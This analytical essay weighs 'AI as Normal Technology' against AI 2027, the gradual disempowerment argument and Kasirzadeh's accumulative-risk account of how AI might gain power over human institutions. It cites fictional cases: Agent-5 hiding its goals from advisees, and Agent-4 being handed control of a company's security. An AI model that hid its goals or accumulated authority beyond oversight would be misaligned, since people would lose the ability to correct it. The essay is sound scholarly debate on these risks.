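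They also agreed that nothing would be normal if someone developed *and deployed* strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. But they don't think a laboratory could build such AI just by scaling up today's models, because the AI would have to learn from the outside world at the outside world's pace. Their concession doesn't cover a company that has strong AGI but uses it only for its own research.

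High benchmark scores won't resolve the two teams' disagreement, because both thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 while still failing at ordinary chores such as booking a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a job. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a gap between benchmark scores and job performance but thinks it is smaller.

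The agreement on secrecy bears most directly on the question of power. Kapoor and colleagues all say that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it. They can reconcile the two claims by saying that outsiders need time and information to prepare their defences, but then the external limits on AI's power depend on someone outside the company knowing what is coming.

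The teams also agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over data centres, technology companies or government decisions. OpenBrain breaks these rules when it lets Agent-4 handle its security and much of its daily operation. If companies and governments followed the rules, the story would stop there. The teams disagree about whether people will follow them and whether they would still be enough against superhuman AI.

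### Whether power would follow

The best evidence would come from the organizations Alexander names. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. But officials can use AI, for example to edit a memo, without giving it any authority. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about medicine, where most doctors in one survey used AI but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. It would be more useful to know what AI systems are allowed to do without approval, and how often people overrule them.

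Bottlenecks that depend on permission are weaker than those that depend on time or materials. A drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years, however clever the AI that designed the drug. A licensing rule lasts only as long as officials keep it, and a more capable AI might help its owners lobby against it, as Alexander expects superintelligence to do. The essay's general claim about external bottlenecks is true only if both kinds hold.

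The story's 6–4 vote depends on a guess about how people behave under pressure. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are some evidence against that guess, since a leading company delayed valuable work after a warning. But OpenAI's incident was public and it had clear evidence of what its agents had done, while OpenBrain's committee had ambiguous evidence and believed that a pause could hand control of the future to China. If a government or company restricted its best AI under the committee's conditions, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a much stronger case that capability doesn't lead to power.

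## The gradual disempowerment argument, which needs no power-seeking

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets most of its authority by giving good advice, but it hides some of its goals from the people it advises. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the world even if no AI had hidden goals, deceived anyone or seized anything. Companies, governments and individuals would hand decisions to AI one at a time, each decision for an ordinary reason such as saving money.

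### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do mainly because these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy.

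Nobody has seen a modern society that doesn't need its people, so the evidence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can stay responsive for other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues also note that even a totalitarian government has to staff its police and army with people, who can refuse orders. Automated forces might obey orders that people would refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, so they don't answer this point.

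Harmful ideas used to have a natural limit too, because an idea that ruined its believers eventually had none left. Ideas that AI systems pass among themselves wouldn't have that limit. An early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could easily take on the same personality. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention Sydney, but as a product whose developers hadn't expected long conversations.

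Kulveit and colleagues make six numbered claims. They defend the claim in the third row below at length, but it isn't one of the six, because in their list they state only what would follow *if* institutions relied less on people.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Granted | Narayanan and Kapoor describe many industries that harmed people until regulators stepped in. |
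| 2. They do so largely because they depend on people | Omitted | The diagram has no place for what institutions need from people. |
| 3. AI replaces people in most of their roles, because competition rewards it | Targeted | Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep the work of directing and checking AI. |
| 4. People lose influence, and institutions drift away from their interests | Merged | The second step covers any loss of control, whatever causes it. |
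| 5. Where institutions already reward harm, AI pursues those rewards more effectively | Mostly granted | Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to amplify existing instabilities in society. |
| 6. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others | Omitted | The diagram is a single chain with no feedback. |
| 7. The loss becomes permanent, which is an existential catastrophe | Targeted | Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic harms are unlikely to be existential. |

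On this argument, trouble in one institution spreads to others, although people usually expect institutions to correct one another. For example, suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but voters now rely on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

### Power that nobody takes

The diagram in "AI as Normal Technology" fits the gradual disempowerment argument well at first, as long as "acquiring power" includes being given it. In this argument, AI systems become more capable, people give them budgets and authority, and later people find that they can't take these back. The diagram has these steps in the right order, which it didn't for Carlsmith's argument. It also hardly matters that the diagram leaves out an AI's goals, because this argument doesn't depend on them.

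Kulveit and colleagues think institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI follows its instructions. A bank's AI makes profitable loans, a news site's AI finds stories that hold readers' attention, and a political party's AI writes messages that win votes. All of them do what their developers and users intend, so they are aligned in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Better alignment in that sense would only make them better at these jobs, so it can't block the second step.

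Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as AI. The second step still concerns alignment under this broader definition, but then someone has to align an institution, such as a labour market, that engineers can't retrain as they can an AI model.

The two arrows are also hard to separate in time. A company that lets an AI set its prices gives up some control by doing so. It could probably reverse that decision, at least early on. But people may not be able to reverse thousands of such decisions together, because any company that returned to slower human managers would lose business to the rest. The two arrows then describe nearly the same step, first in one organization and then in society as a whole.

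Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about the first arrow, but wrong that they rely on aligning individual systems. Kulveit and colleagues would intervene at the first arrow by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI can own, and taxing AI revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation that keeps people in control, but the two sides disagree about whether such limits would last. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be mostly stopgaps, since the more burdensome a rule is, the more people gain by evading it.

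### Whether people will keep the work of control

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is a prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes telling it exactly what to do. They point out that most work was manual before the Industrial Revolution, and that factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring machines. Truck drivers already do a lot besides driving, such as inspecting their vehicles, securing freight and dealing with paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that automating a task makes it cheap, so people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do.

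If this is right, it defeats most of the disempowerment argument, because institutions that need people to run their AI still depend on people. But it matters how many they need. If a factory replaces a hundred workers with three supervisors, all of its remaining jobs involve control, but 97 people have lost their leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor predict the share of jobs that will involve control, which leaves open how many jobs there will be.

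Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones, whereas AI could also learn the new tasks people move to. Supervision may be one of those tasks, since Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simple, reliable AI oversee more capable AI. Labour's share of the economy is a partial test. If it stayed near 60% while AI took over much of today's office work, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

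"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that companies will want to keep people in charge. AI that does whole jobs is harder to follow and control, and the paper predicts that the resulting risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". It says poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". This is persuasive for AI that makes many mistakes, but the disempowerment argument concerns AI that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Companies then have a business reason to remove the people, so the check weakens as AI improves.

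Besides, a company mainly worries about errors that cost it money. It could control its AI very well while people outside the company had less and less influence over the company. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in their future, control is "primarily in the hands of people and organizations". Kulveit and colleagues fear that organizations will stop needing people, so for them it matters a great deal whether people or organizations have that control.

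### A benefits office, stage by stage

Suppose a public office decides 100,000 applications for disability benefits a year. One official can decide 20 a day, or about 4,400 a year, so the office needs 23 officials. It might hand over the work like this:

1. AI summarizes the applications, and officials decide them.
2. AI recommends a decision, and an official approves each one.
3. AI decides most applications, and officials decide the 5% that it marks as doubtful.
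4. AI also hears appeals, chooses which cases count as doubtful and drafts changes to the rules. A second AI audits the first.
5. Most of the government works this way and lives on taxes from AI companies. Applicants can still vote and complain, but no official understands the rules well enough to change them.

Both sides expect the office to move past stage 2, because having people approve every action tends to lose out to less safe alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the process to settle around stage 3, with people checking the AI, handling hard cases and deciding what it should do. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the process to stop by itself. A law might hold the office at stage 3 for a while, but they would expect pressure to cut costs and save time to gradually weaken that law.

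The arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor at first. At stage 3, officials decide 5,000 applications a year, little more than one person's work. Reaching that stage saves about 22 salaries, while removing the last official saves only one, so there is much less pressure to continue. But when decisions are cheap, people want more of them. If the office had its AI reassess every applicant weekly, deciding the doubtful 5% of the 5.2 million cases a year would take 59 officials. That workload would soon lead someone to suggest marking fewer cases as doubtful.

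Kulveit and colleagues' argument is harder to apply to a public office, because no competitor can put it out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments are often too cautious about AI, although New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. They also warn that if agencies move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. That would be another way of handing over power, and those companies would face competition.

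### Decisive and accumulative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor list slow harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. They say that if AI is normal technology, these matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They compare this shift of focus to a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. Decisive risk is that an abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, ends humanity or its prospects. Accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and deepfakes have made public debate almost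 impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on threat actors such as cyberattackers, while their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". Her example does rely on such actors, but her hypothesis relies on them less, since it requires only a trigger, and she thinks a modest one could be enough. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires neither an attacker nor a trigger, so it is closer than hers to Narayanan and Kapoor's concern.

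Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic risks "extremely serious" but unlikely to be existential, and they offer little argument for the second claim beyond historical precedent. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and people responded with new political movements such as socialism. But workers could win concessions partly because factory owners needed their labor. If AI replaced most workers, later generations wouldn't have that bargaining power, so the precedent doesn't establish that they could respond as effectively.

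Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of how quickly trouble can spread. Covid-19 does show that, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Resilience, the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, suits Kasirzadeh's scenario better than Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A better-protected power grid might survive the attack in her example, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require anything to break. Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say in the economy's direction, and *absolute* disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen in a very resilient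 economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals to protect the free press and keep labour markets fair are more relevant to gradual disempowerment.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of possible disasters, also places much of the work of managing this risk "downstream", but it uses the word to refer to how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are met. Managing those is a much larger job than screening emails or limiting an AI's access.

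### Would everyone lose power?

A critic who liked much of the disempowerment paper argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of its argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. Even after people stopped earning wages, some would still own capital, which their AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. The critic also found it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them. The critic guessed that a world in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

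This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* people would lose their influence. It offers much less reassurance to people without capital, who would be nearly as powerless if a few dozen owners were in control as if nobody were. The danger would also be of a different kind, because some people would still control the AI.

The argument's defenders answered that formal ownership doesn't guarantee real power. Britain collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, a government's AI might serve the government as an institution, while the officials nominally in charge just signed what the AI produced. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, so their loss was neither gradual nor unresisted. The defenders have a better point about property, which is safe only while the state protects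 it. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn more after losing them, as a worker who loses her savings can.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objected that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include only the feedback that makes the risk worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and society adjusts to it. But Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, which gives little support to the orderly adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Kulveit et al. do mention resistance, but they expect competitors to displace those who resist, and they don't give enough support for that prediction.

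The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, with AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect slow adoption to give institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would meanwhile be losing the influence they need to respond. Whether people can respond depends largely on timing. A government that still depends on its citizens' taxes could probably pass a law requiring human oversight, but the same law might be much harder to pass once the government depends on taxes from AI companies. To notice the loss of influence in time, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track things like the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
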